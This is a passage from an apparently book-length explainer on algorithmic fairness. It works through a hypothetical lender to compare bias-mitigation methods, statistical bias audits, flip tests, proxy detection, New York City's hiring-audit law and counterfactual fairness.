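The learner can also play the game without gender as a feature. It must then treat men and women with the same features alike, so it averages their surcharges and discounts, weighted by the share of each gender among people with those features. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) write this average using the estimated probability of each gender given the other features. They use it in a post-processing method that can also run without gender at decision time.

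Suppose the lender's only other information is the repayment band. Women make up a third of the 0.9 band, half of the 0.7 and 0.3 bands, and three-quarters of the 0.5 band. A surcharge of *s* raises the threshold by *s*/3 for the 0.9 band, leaves it unchanged for the 0.7 and 0.3 bands, and lowers it by *s*/2 for the 0.5 band. The lender's decisions stay the same until *s* reaches 0.2, when the 0.5 band breaks even. To equalise selection rates, the lender then has to approve that whole band, including the men, and its gain falls to 100 units. Equal selection rates therefore reduce the lender's gain by 20 units if the classifier has no access to gender, compared with 10 if it does.

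### Before training: changing the data

Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, leaves the training records as they are but counts some more heavily than others. The weight of a record with gender *a* and label *y* is

P(*A* = *a*) × P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*),

which is the share such records would have if repayment were unrelated to gender, divided by their actual share. Suppose the lender trains on 1,000 past borrowers with the same make-up as its current applicants, 640 of whom repaid.

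| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 340 records, weight 0.94 | 160 records, weight 1.13 |
| Women | 300 records, weight 1.07 | 200 records, weight 0.90 |

After weighting, the base rate is 64% for both genders. The lender trains its model on the weighted records in the usual way.

With these figures, however, no decision changes. If gender is a feature, scores rise to 0.54 for women in the 0.5 band and fall to 0.66 for men in the 0.7 band, so neither crosses 0.6. If gender is not a feature, scores move by at most 0.02. The gap in selection rates remains 20 points because the weights make the labels independent of gender, while the board's rule applies to decisions.

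Reweighting with gender as a feature is equivalent to applying thresholds of about 0.64 for men and 0.56 for women to the original scores. If many applicants scored near 0.6, reweighting would close part of the gap. This fits the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, in which reweighting balanced accuracy and fairness efficiently but often left a substantial disparity.

Another approach is to transform the features until they contain no information about gender. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes a version based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The engineer chooses a target distribution in which the features are independent of gender, then maps men's and women's features onto it. Any model that uses only the transformed features will also make predictions that are independent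 of gender. The transformation has to work on all the features jointly, because a combination of features may reveal gender even if no single one does.

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint to scores after training. The method ranks each person within their own group and gives people with the same rank the same new score. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the new score is the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. In the lender's case, the man ranked 150th among men scores 0.9 and the woman ranked 150th among women scores 0.7, so both receive 0.8. Any single threshold on the new scores then selects men and women at the same rate.

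### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Gender during training | Gender at decision time | Training runs | Selection rates on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No | One | No guarantee |
| Transformed features | Yes | Yes | One | Equal, as far as the new features are independent of gender |
| Reductions | Yes | No | Many | Within the tolerance plus a margin that shrinks with more data |
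| Group thresholds | Only to set the thresholds | Yes | None beyond the original model | Equal apart from sampling error |

All four methods need records of gender at some stage, but Regulation B prohibits US lenders from collecting them for most loans. The regulation also prohibits separate thresholds for men and women.

Every guarantee in the last column assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the training data. For reductions, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of classifier, the margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records in the group. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many records, and the smaller group has the larger margin. For their post-processing method, Chzhen and colleagues prove finite-sample limits on both the extra error and the constraint violation.

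Chance also affects each year's results. Suppose the lender's rule approves exactly 60% of men and 60% of women in the long run. With 500 applicants of each gender, the standard deviation of the yearly gap is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 3.1 points. The gap would exceed 5 points by chance alone in about one year in ten. A board that sets a 5-point ceiling needs to say whether the ceiling applies to the rule's long-run gap or to each year's gap.

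If the population changes, the guarantees no longer apply. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) adjusted models to give equal selection rates by race in one US state and tested them in others. The rates were often no longer equal, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable. Time mattered less, since a model that met the condition on national data from 2014 still met it on data from each year to 2018, although its accuracy declined slightly. A lender that expands into a new region should therefore reset its thresholds.

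### Which method works best

Many researchers expect in-processing to do best because it pursues accuracy and fairness together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents this as its main advantage. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found in-processing in 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined and pre-processing in 37.9%.

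The largest comparison supports the opposite conclusion. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets of up to 2.3 million people. They paired four standard kinds of model with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, including reductions, and tried 50 settings for each combination. The protected attribute was race, and the constraint was equal error rates.

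Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to group thresholds in two ways. Researchers usually made the thresholds meet the constraint exactly while allowing other methods some tolerance, and they often compared methods built on models of different quality. To correct the second problem, Cruz and Hardt ignored the constraint and chose the most accurate thresholds for each constrained model. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and set group thresholds on it for every level of tolerance.

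On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of tolerance, within statistical error. Pre-processing did poorly. The in-processing methods did better, but the main version of reductions took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Still, on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the fairness methods.

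One explanation comes from an earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, group thresholds on that score are close to the best possible way of equalising error rates. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the largest difference between the distributions of the actual and ideal scores within any combination of group and outcome. The extra expected loss is then at most 2√2 × *d*, so a *d* of 0.01 adds no more than about 0.03. Standard models probably come close to ideal scores on census tables. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where the gap may be larger.

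Their result does not settle the lender's question, since it concerns race and error rates, not gender and selection rates. It also assumes the lender may use the protected attribute in its decisions. Hardt helped invent the threshold method, so independent evidence is especially useful.

#### Why researchers distrust the Adult data

Much of the older evidence comes from Adult, the 1994 census extract on which Criado and colleagues also tested their rule-checking program. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on fairness that used it. The dataset's income cut-off of $50,000 was high for 1994, at the 76th percentile for the population and the 89th for women. Because so few women earned that much, a model that always predicted a low income would be right about most of them. A simple model was more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), whereas models more often do worse on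 disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues traced the original census records and varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000, which changed both the size of the disparities and the effect of each method. Enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income, than at $50,000. When a paper reports that a fix loses little accuracy on Adult, the result may therefore be due to the cut-off.

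"Retiring Adult" introduced replacement datasets, built from newer census surveys, that Cruz and Hardt later used. On national income data from 2018, an unconstrained model was 81.7% accurate and had a gap of 17.7 percentage points between the rates at which it predicted a high income for white and Black people. Using separate decision thresholds for each group cut the gap to 0.3 points and accuracy to 79.2%. A well-known method that transforms the features left a gap of 16.6 points and lowered accuracy further, to 78.7%.

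#### Evidence from 2026

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared all three places to intervene on four datasets. In two of them, Adult and a newer census dataset for Utah, the protected attribute was gender. They focused mainly on models trained on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, with noise added to protect privacy. Post-processing gave the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighting reliably reduced gaps in selection rates but lowered accuracy somewhat. Reductions kept accuracy high but corrected less of the disparity. These results support Cruz and Hardt, although noisy artificial data may suit some methods better than others.

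Newer methods mostly make the existing ones more flexible. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended reductions to handle several constraints at once and decisions with more than two outcomes, so a lender could sort applications into approve, refuse and refer to an officer. They tested their version against six other methods on ten datasets and reported improvements in fairness of up to 92%. Chzhen and colleagues' method can combine a fairness constraint with a limit on how many decisions differ from the previous model's, which would suit a lender that does not want to surprise its customers.

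A method may also do less than its name suggests. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs a trained model twice on each person, once with each value of gender or another protected attribute, and averages the two scores. The average does not depend directly on the attribute, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. But the gap in selection rates fell by at most 38%, because other features still carried information about the group. The lender's model never uses gender, so the two scores would be identical and the method would change nothing. Arévalo and Oliva tested it on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data. Cruz and Hardt avoided the last two, and note that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the German data.

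### A constraint in a commercial hiring system

The American company pymetrics built a gender constraint into a product more simply, by testing each model and releasing only those that passed. Job candidates played short computer games designed to measure traits such as attention and attitude to risk. Successful current employees of the hiring firm played the same games, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish them from a wider pool of players. The company then ran the model on a separate set of people whose gender and ethnicity it knew, and compared the groups' selection rates under the four-fifths rule. If a model failed, the company adjusted it and tested it again. The model could recommend candidates without information about their gender.

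Christo Wilson and other researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics' system and published the results in 2021. After examining the source code and data, they concluded that the company carried out the fairness tests as it had described. Pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees co-authored the paper, though few hiring firms had let outsiders see so much.

The audit did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and the four-fifths rule does not measure this either. Within each gender, the model's recommendations still depended on its labels, which came from the people each employer had already hired and considered successful.

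## Checking the outputs: comparing groups and switching gender

An auditor can check a classifier for gender-neutrality without seeing inside it. With a list of loan applicants and decisions, the auditor can compare approval rates for men and women. An auditor who can also submit applications can change the gender on a form and see whether the decision changes. A classifier can approve men and women at different rates even if changing the gender on a form doesn't change its decision.

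### Comparing approval rates

The lender's approval rates of 70% for men and 50% for women give an impact ratio of 0.71. That figure is exact for its 500 male and 500 female applicants, but an auditor who wants to judge the lender's decision rule has to allow for chance.

The usual method is the two-proportion test. It starts from the assumption that the rule approves men and women equally often in the long run, at the overall rate of 600 out of 1,000. It then divides the observed gap by the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

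*z* = (0.70 − 0.50) / √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.20 / 0.031 ≈ 6.5.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. A *z* of 6.5 would happen by chance about once in ten billion audits.

If only 20 men and 20 women apply and the lender approves 14 of the men and 10 of the women, the approval rates are still 70% and 50%, but the standard error is 0.155 and *z* is 1.3. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. That formula is rough for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives 33%. Either way, the auditor would not report a significant difference. When the true rates are 70% and 50%, a sample of this size gives a significant result only about one time in four, so a small lender can pass most of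 its audits with a 20-point gap.

The impact ratio is also unreliable in small samples, but in the other direction, because it can fall below 0.8 by chance. A lender that gave all 40 applicants the same 60% chance of approval would still have an impact ratio below 0.8 about 38% of the time. In very large samples, trivial gaps become statistically significant. With 500,000 applicants of each gender, approval rates of 60% and 59.7% give a *z* of about 3, although the impact ratio is 0.995.

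A confidence interval conveys both the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For the gap, it is approximately

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500).

| | 500 men and 500 women | 20 men and 20 women |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Gap, with 95% interval | 20 points (14 to 26) | 20 points (−10 to 50) |
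| Impact ratio, with 95% interval | 0.71 (0.64 to 0.79) | 0.71 (0.42 to 1.21) |

With the larger sample, the auditor can conclude that the lender breaks both the four-fifths rule and the board's 5-point ceiling, because neither limit falls within that sample's interval. The smaller sample is compatible with a lending rule that favors women.

Proving compliance takes a lot of data. If the lender approved 60% of 500 men and 60% of 500 women, the confidence interval for the gap would still run from −6 to 6 points, so the true gap could exceed the ceiling. Even with no observed gap, the auditor would need about 740 applicants of each gender to rule out a gap above the ceiling. The board therefore has to decide whether the lender passes unless the auditor proves a violation, or fails unless the lender proves compliance.

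Testing many groups produces more false alarms. A lender that tests 20 branches separately has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if no branch has a real gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 branches *z* must exceed about 3.0, but this makes real gaps harder to find. If the lender's 1,000 applicants were spread evenly over the branches, a typical branch would have a *z* of about 1.4 and nearly all the branches would pass. An auditor who wants to know about the lender as a whole should test all the applicants together.

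#### When gender is missing

In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of hiring audits in New York City, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculate how much missing records could change an audit's results. For each group, they assume that everyone with no recorded gender belongs to it, and that the employer selected either all of them or none. If 100 more of the lender's applicants had left the gender question blank, the women's approval rate would lie between 250/600 and 350/600, and the impact ratio between 0.60 and 0.83.

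This calculation leaves the men's rate unchanged. The lender can calculate the ratio's range more accurately because it knows how many of the 100 it approved. If it approved 60, the ratio is highest, at 0.85, when those 60 are all women and the 40 it refused are all men. It is lowest, at 0.63, when the 60 are all men and the 40 are all women. So if one applicant in eleven leaves the question blank, the auditor can't be sure whether the lender breaks the four-fifths rule.

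For most US loans, nobody records gender. An auditor can guess it from first names, but wrong guesses mix the groups and make them look more alike. If the guess is wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women, the lender's approval rates appear to be 68% and 52%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets a loan.

### Switching the recorded gender

In a flip test, the auditor changes the recorded gender of an applicant, leaves everything else alone and compares the two decisions. A classifier *f* passes if

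*f*(*x*, man) = *f*(*x*, woman)

for every set of other features *x* that the auditor tries. The lender's model does not use gender, so the test changes none of its 1,000 decisions.

Passing this test shows that the decisions in the tested cases did not depend on the gender field. This rules out a scoring system like Svea Ekonomi's, which gave women more points than men. It does not show that men and women get loans at similar rates, or that the other features contain no information about gender. The loan officers' rule against career breaks also passes, because changing "woman" to "man" on an applicant's form leaves her career break on it, and the officers still refuse the loan.

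A model can use gender and still pass the gender-switching test. When the lender reweighted its training data and included gender as a feature, women's scores were 3 to 9 points higher than those of men in the same repayment band. In each band, both scores were on the same side of the 0.6 threshold, so switching gender would change every score but no decision. An auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, if the lender will provide the scores.

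Failing the flip test shows that gender affected a decision, but the board may have intended that. The most profitable way for the lender to approve 60% of each gender was to use a different threshold for each, with a lottery for applicants exactly at the threshold. If everyone kept the same lottery number, switching gender would change about 167 of the 1,000 decisions. The lender would then fail the flip test because it had followed a rule requiring equal selection rates.

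The direction of the changes matters too. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2022), in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, describe a test on records of young offenders in Catalonia, with foreign status as the protected attribute. Of the foreigners a model predicted would reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been recorded as locals. No local would have received a more favourable prediction if recorded as a foreigner. When the researchers removed foreign status and retrained the model, it used national group as a substitute.

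Goethals and colleagues search for the smallest change to a person's record that would reverse a decision. Many similar methods leave out changes a person could not make, such as having a different native language, because such changes are useless as advice. Goethals and colleagues include them because they can reveal discrimination. They also want independent auditors to run the tests, since a model's owner could choose explanations that conceal bias.

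### People who cannot exist

Switching only the gender of a woman on maternity leave produces a man on maternity leave. The training data contain no such person, so the model's decision about him is weak evidence of how it treats real men. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that such impossible combinations can make the flip test find bias in a fair classifier or miss it in a biased one.

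Switching gender can cause a false alarm because of the way a program stores data. Some programs have separate fields for "male" and "female", each either 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives a bonus to anyone who is male and met their goals, or female and met their goals. If an auditor takes a man who met his goals and changes his "male" field to 0 without changing "female" to 1, he is recorded as neither and gets no bonus. The test suggests discrimination, although the model gives the bonus to every real employee who met their goals.

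The opposite error is more serious. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, before or after the birth, unless they are part-time and took both kinds. Company policy requires women who give birth to take both and forbids part-time men to. The rule doesn't mention gender, and it passes a flip test restricted to people who can exist. Yet among part-time employees who have taken leave, it refuses every woman and accepts every man.

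Cooper and Bousdira propose looking at the reasons for a decision instead. They define an explanation as a smallest set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision for everyone who shares those facts, counting only people who can exist. They discard any explanation that covers only some of the people covered by another. For a part-time woman who took both kinds of leave, one explanation is "part-time and took both". Another is "part-time and female", which covers the same people plus part-time women who took no leave. They therefore discard the first explanation and keep the second, and they call the decision unfair because the second includes gender.

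They distinguish a strict standard, under which no surviving explanation may include gender, from a weaker standard, under which at least one surviving explanation must leave it out. A rule that relies on a field identical to gender passes the weaker standard, because that field explains the decision as well as gender does. They prove that if no constraint links gender to the other features, both standards give the same result as the flip test over all possible people.

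The method needs a complete list of the constraints, and it counts only those that hold without exception. Women are more likely than men to have taken a career break, but some men have taken one too, so the officers' rule would still pass. Checking explanations also seems computationally harder than running the flip test. As a practical compromise, an auditor with fewer resources could change linked fields together, for example turning maternity leave into paternity leave, and report how many cases had no sensible counterpart.

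### Measuring how much an input matters

The flip test gives a yes or no for each person. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, introduced a measure of degree. The auditor first chooses a quantity of interest *Q*, such as the approval rate for women or the gap between men and women. The influence of input *i* is

influence(*i*) = *Q*(real inputs) − *Q*(inputs with *i* randomised).

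To randomise an input, the auditor replaces each person's value with one drawn at random from the whole population and leaves that person's other inputs unchanged. This breaks any link between the input and the rest of the record.

In the earlier fire-service example, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a strength test, and the service hires everyone who passes. Randomising gender changes no hiring decisions, so gender has zero influence. Randomising the test results gives both genders the overall pass rate of 60% on average. This reduces the average hiring gap from 40 points to zero, so the test's influence on the gap is 40 points. Datta and colleagues use a similar example of a moving company, and point out that the distinction between the influence of gender and the influence of the test matters in law because an employer may be able to justify a strength requirement but not a preference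 for men.

Randomising one input at a time can miss an influence. If a lender approves only men with high incomes, a woman with a low income meets neither condition, so changing only her gender or only her income would not get her a loan. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in the Adult census data, where no single input influenced the model's prediction for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

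They therefore also randomise sets of inputs. If half of all applicants are men, and half of each gender have high incomes, randomising both inputs gives the woman a one-in-four chance of approval. They divide this effect between the two inputs using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. The auditor randomises the inputs one after another, records how much each step adds to the chance of a different decision, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

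| Chance of a different decision | Woman with a low income | Woman with a high income |
|---|---|---|
| Gender randomised | 0 | 1/2 |
| Income randomised | 0 | 0 |
| Both randomised | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Average contribution of gender** | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| **Average contribution of income** | 1/8 | −1/8 |

For the woman with a low income, the first input adds nothing and the second adds one-quarter, in either order, so each averages one-eighth. For the woman with a high income, gender adds one-half if it comes first and one-quarter if it comes second, an average of three-eighths. Income gets a negative value because her income already met the requirement, so randomising it can only reduce her chance of approval. In both columns, the two contributions add up to one-quarter, the share of applicants who receive a different decision from hers.

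Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice auditors estimate the average from a random sample. For a quantity between 0 and 1, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the true value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the dataset's size.

The measure has some of the flip test's weaknesses. Randomising inputs creates impossible profiles, such as men on maternity leave, and the measured influence of gender is always zero for a model that doesn't receive it as an input. But an auditor can also rank the other inputs by their influence on the gap, which helps to identify the proxies that produce it.

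### Audits under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish comparisons of this kind. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

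The auditor has to compute a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or the share of the group scoring above the median if the tool scores them. The audit must also give each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest group's rate.

The median can be misleading if the employer uses a different cut-off. The median score of the hypothetical lender's 1,000 applicants is 0.7. Only people in the 0.9 band score higher, which is 40% of the men and 20% of the women. If the lender had to follow this rule, it would report a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.71.

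Local Law 144 sets no minimum legal ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to do anything when an audit reveals a disparity. Auditors may choose to examine more than the required figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

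#### What employers published

Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants.

The others did not necessarily break the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that, because of this and other problems, researchers cannot know whether the law reduces or increases discrimination.

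In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all involved race, or race combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. This is some evidence that the tools treated men and women similarly, but the data were poor. In 83% of audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and race, the figure was 28%.

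Auditors may use invented test data when they have too few real cases, and one audit generated its candidates' scores with a random-number function. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide disparities that cancel out. If one employer selects 60% of men and 30% of women, and another of the same size does the reverse, the pooled impact ratio is 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

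#### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

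DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better reviews of bias audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits for employers and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

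The penalties could become substantial if DCWP imposed them. In American Legal Publishing's online edition of the city code, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP in general. The department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

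## Tracing influence through proxies and causes, and proving its absence

The hypothetical lender's model does not receive gender, so it passes every flip test, and the measured influence of gender on its decisions is zero. Gender can still affect the decisions through proxies. Suppose career breaks are more common than in the earlier examples, and 40% of women and 10% of men have taken one. Half of the lender's 1,000 applicants are women, so 200 women and 50 men have taken a break. The chance that an applicant is a woman is therefore 80% (200/250) among those who have taken a break and 40% (300/750) among those who haven't.

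That is enough for a model to pass on a prejudice against women without having gender as an input. Suppose loan officers used to deduct 10 points from every woman's score and ignored career breaks. A model trained on those scores, with gender included, would also deduct 10 points from women and nothing for a break. If the lender removes gender, the most accurate model deducts the average for each group, which is 8 points for people with a break and 4 points for everyone else. Men and women with a break now score 4 points lower than they would without one, although the officers never deducted points for breaks.

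In *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks*, Grabowicz (2022) calls this effect the inducement of indirect discrimination. The proposed remedy, similar to Arévalo and Oliva's, is to average a model's predictions over the protected attribute. In the example, everyone loses 5 points and career breaks no longer affect the score. If breaks did predict default, the averaged model would still count them.

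### How well the inputs predict gender

An auditor can test for proxies without access to the lender's model. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which the auditor trains a classifier to predict gender from the lender's inputs. If even the best possible classifier does little better than chance, no lending model that uses only those inputs can approve men and women at very different rates.

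The balanced error rate measures how accurately gender can be predicted. It is the average of the share of women mistaken for men and the share of men mistaken for women. Random guessing gives 50%. Guessing "woman" for everyone with a career break and "man" for everyone else misclassifies 60% of the women and 10% of the men, for a balanced error rate of 35%.

The cut-off comes from the four-fifths rule. If a model approves a share *β* of women and breaks the rule, it approves more than 1.25*β* of men. The auditor could then use the decisions themselves to predict gender, guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused. These guesses are wrong about a share *β* of the women and less than 1 − 1.25*β* of the men, so the balanced error rate is below

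½ × (*β* + 1 − 1.25*β*) = ½ − *β*/8.

If no classifier can get below that figure, no model with that approval rate for women can break the rule. For a lender that approves half the women, the cut-off is 43.75%. A classifier using only career breaks gets the error down to 35%, so the lender's data fail the test. A model could break the rule by approving everyone without a career break, which is 90% of the men and 60% of the women.

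A pass would cover every model built on the same inputs and population, including secret ones, as long as the approval rate for women did not fall. But a pass is hard to establish, because an auditor who fails to predict gender may just have a poor classifier. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. Low approval rates also weaken the test. A lender that approves 4% of men and 2% of women has an impact ratio of 0.5, but its decisions predict gender with an error of 49%, and the cut-off is 49.75%. It takes a lot of data to distinguish either figure from the 50% expected by chance.

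In experiments on three datasets, Feldman and colleagues found that data passing the test never produced an impact ratio much below 0.8. They repaired data that failed the test by taking one feature at a time and moving each numerical value to the same rank in a distribution common to both groups. On the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, with age as the attribute, it lowered balanced accuracy from 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

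### Whether the proxy drives the decision

Feldman's test shows only what a model could do with its inputs, so it gives the same result for a model that refuses everyone with a career break and a model that receives the same information but ignores it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter notion, proxy use, which requires that the proxy also affect the decision.

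They split a program into an intermediate calculation and the rest of the program. The calculation counts as proxy use if its association with gender and its influence on the decision both exceed their thresholds. They measure association by how much the calculation's result and gender reveal about each other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Influence is the chance that randomising the result changes the decision.

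Suppose that career breaks are equally common in every band, and that the lender copies its officers' rule and refuses people in the 0.7 band who have taken one. The association between breaks and gender is then about 0.05. The 0.7 band contains 30% of applicants, and randomly replacing their break status changes 37.5% of the decisions in that band, so the influence of breaks is about 11%. The influence is zero for a model that ignores breaks. An association of 0.05 sounds negligible, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many harmless features.

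Under this definition, a proxy must predict gender, and gender must predict the proxy. If the first condition were enough, almost every model would count as using a proxy, because a large enough set of inputs can nearly always predict gender. But gender does not predict the whole set of inputs, so the set is not a proxy.

The program needs to be examined as well as its decisions because the effects of using gender can cancel out. In a variation on one of their examples, a lender infers gender from other data and offers loans to men who want one and to women who have shown little interest. If half of each group wants a loan, the lender makes offers to 50% of men and 50% of women. Comparing the offer rates would show no difference, though few of the women will accept. The program still infers gender and uses it to decide who gets an offer.

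Datta and colleagues detect proxy use by testing every expression in a program against both thresholds. A person then has to decide which proxies are acceptable. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), proves that the tests find every case that meets the definition of proxy use and no others. It applies the same definition to private information such as pregnancy.

Two of their tests show why a person is needed. In the first, they treated the Adult data as if a bank were using predicted income to approve loans. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that classifies people by checking one attribute at a time. The tree first checked a relationship field whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". In the second, they used 125 Japanese credit applications from 1992, which came with an expert's rules, including one to reject jobless unmarried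 women. After they removed gender, the tree first checked whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness had a 0.020 association with gender, four times that of the model's final decisions. A bank could probably justify considering employment, but it would struggle to justify treating wives differently from husbands.

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions they consider natural, so their definition also depends on how the program is written. Two programs that make identical decisions can therefore get different verdicts. Many weak proxies can also escape detection even if their combined influence is large. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) raises the opposite concern, that some learning methods use any feature with even a small association with the outcome, so every available feature might count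 as a proxy. It suggests that auditors start with the features that have the largest effect.

### Counterfactual fairness

Neither test accounts for why women have more career breaks or whether the reason matters. Causal accounts of fairness start with a graph in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In the lender's case, arrows might run from gender to career breaks, from career breaks to income, and from income to the lending decision. An arrow straight from gender to the decision would represent direct use of gender. Background factors such as diligence also affect income, but no arrow runs from gender to them.

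Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been if the person's gender had been different. If *U* stands for the background factors, a woman with features *x* must have the same chance of approval in both cases:

P(*D* with *A* set to *m*, given *U* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *w*) = P(*D* with *A* set to *w*, given *U* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *w*).

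The same must hold for men. To calculate the left-hand side, suppose men earn $34,000 + *U*, women earn $30,000 + *U*, and one woman earns $33,000.

1. Infer her background factors from what is known. Her *U* is $3,000.
2. Set her gender to "man" and leave *U* alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on gender. Her income would be $37,000.

A lender that approves applicants with incomes of at least $35,000 refuses her but would have approved her had she been a man, so it violates counterfactual fairness. The lender still passes the flip test, because changing only the gender field leaves her income at $33,000. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) develops a logical method for checking counterfactual fairness and stresses that gender influences a person's other features directly and indirectly.

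The lender can comply by deciding on *U* instead of income. If it approves everyone whose *U* is at least $3,000, the income cut-off is $37,000 for men and $33,000 for women. Under this causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to a separate income threshold for each gender, which Regulation B forbids US lenders to use. The simplest alternative is to use only features that gender does not affect, but gender affects most features that are useful to a lender.

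Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected every available feature, so they assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affects test scores and grades but not race or sex, and estimated it for each student. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.918 for a version with stronger assumptions and 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex. Under their causal model, however, sex had very little effect on earlier grades and test scores, so the ordinary predictors were already close to fair by sex, and the loss of accuracy reflects adjustment for race more than for sex.

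#### The dispute over equal selection rates

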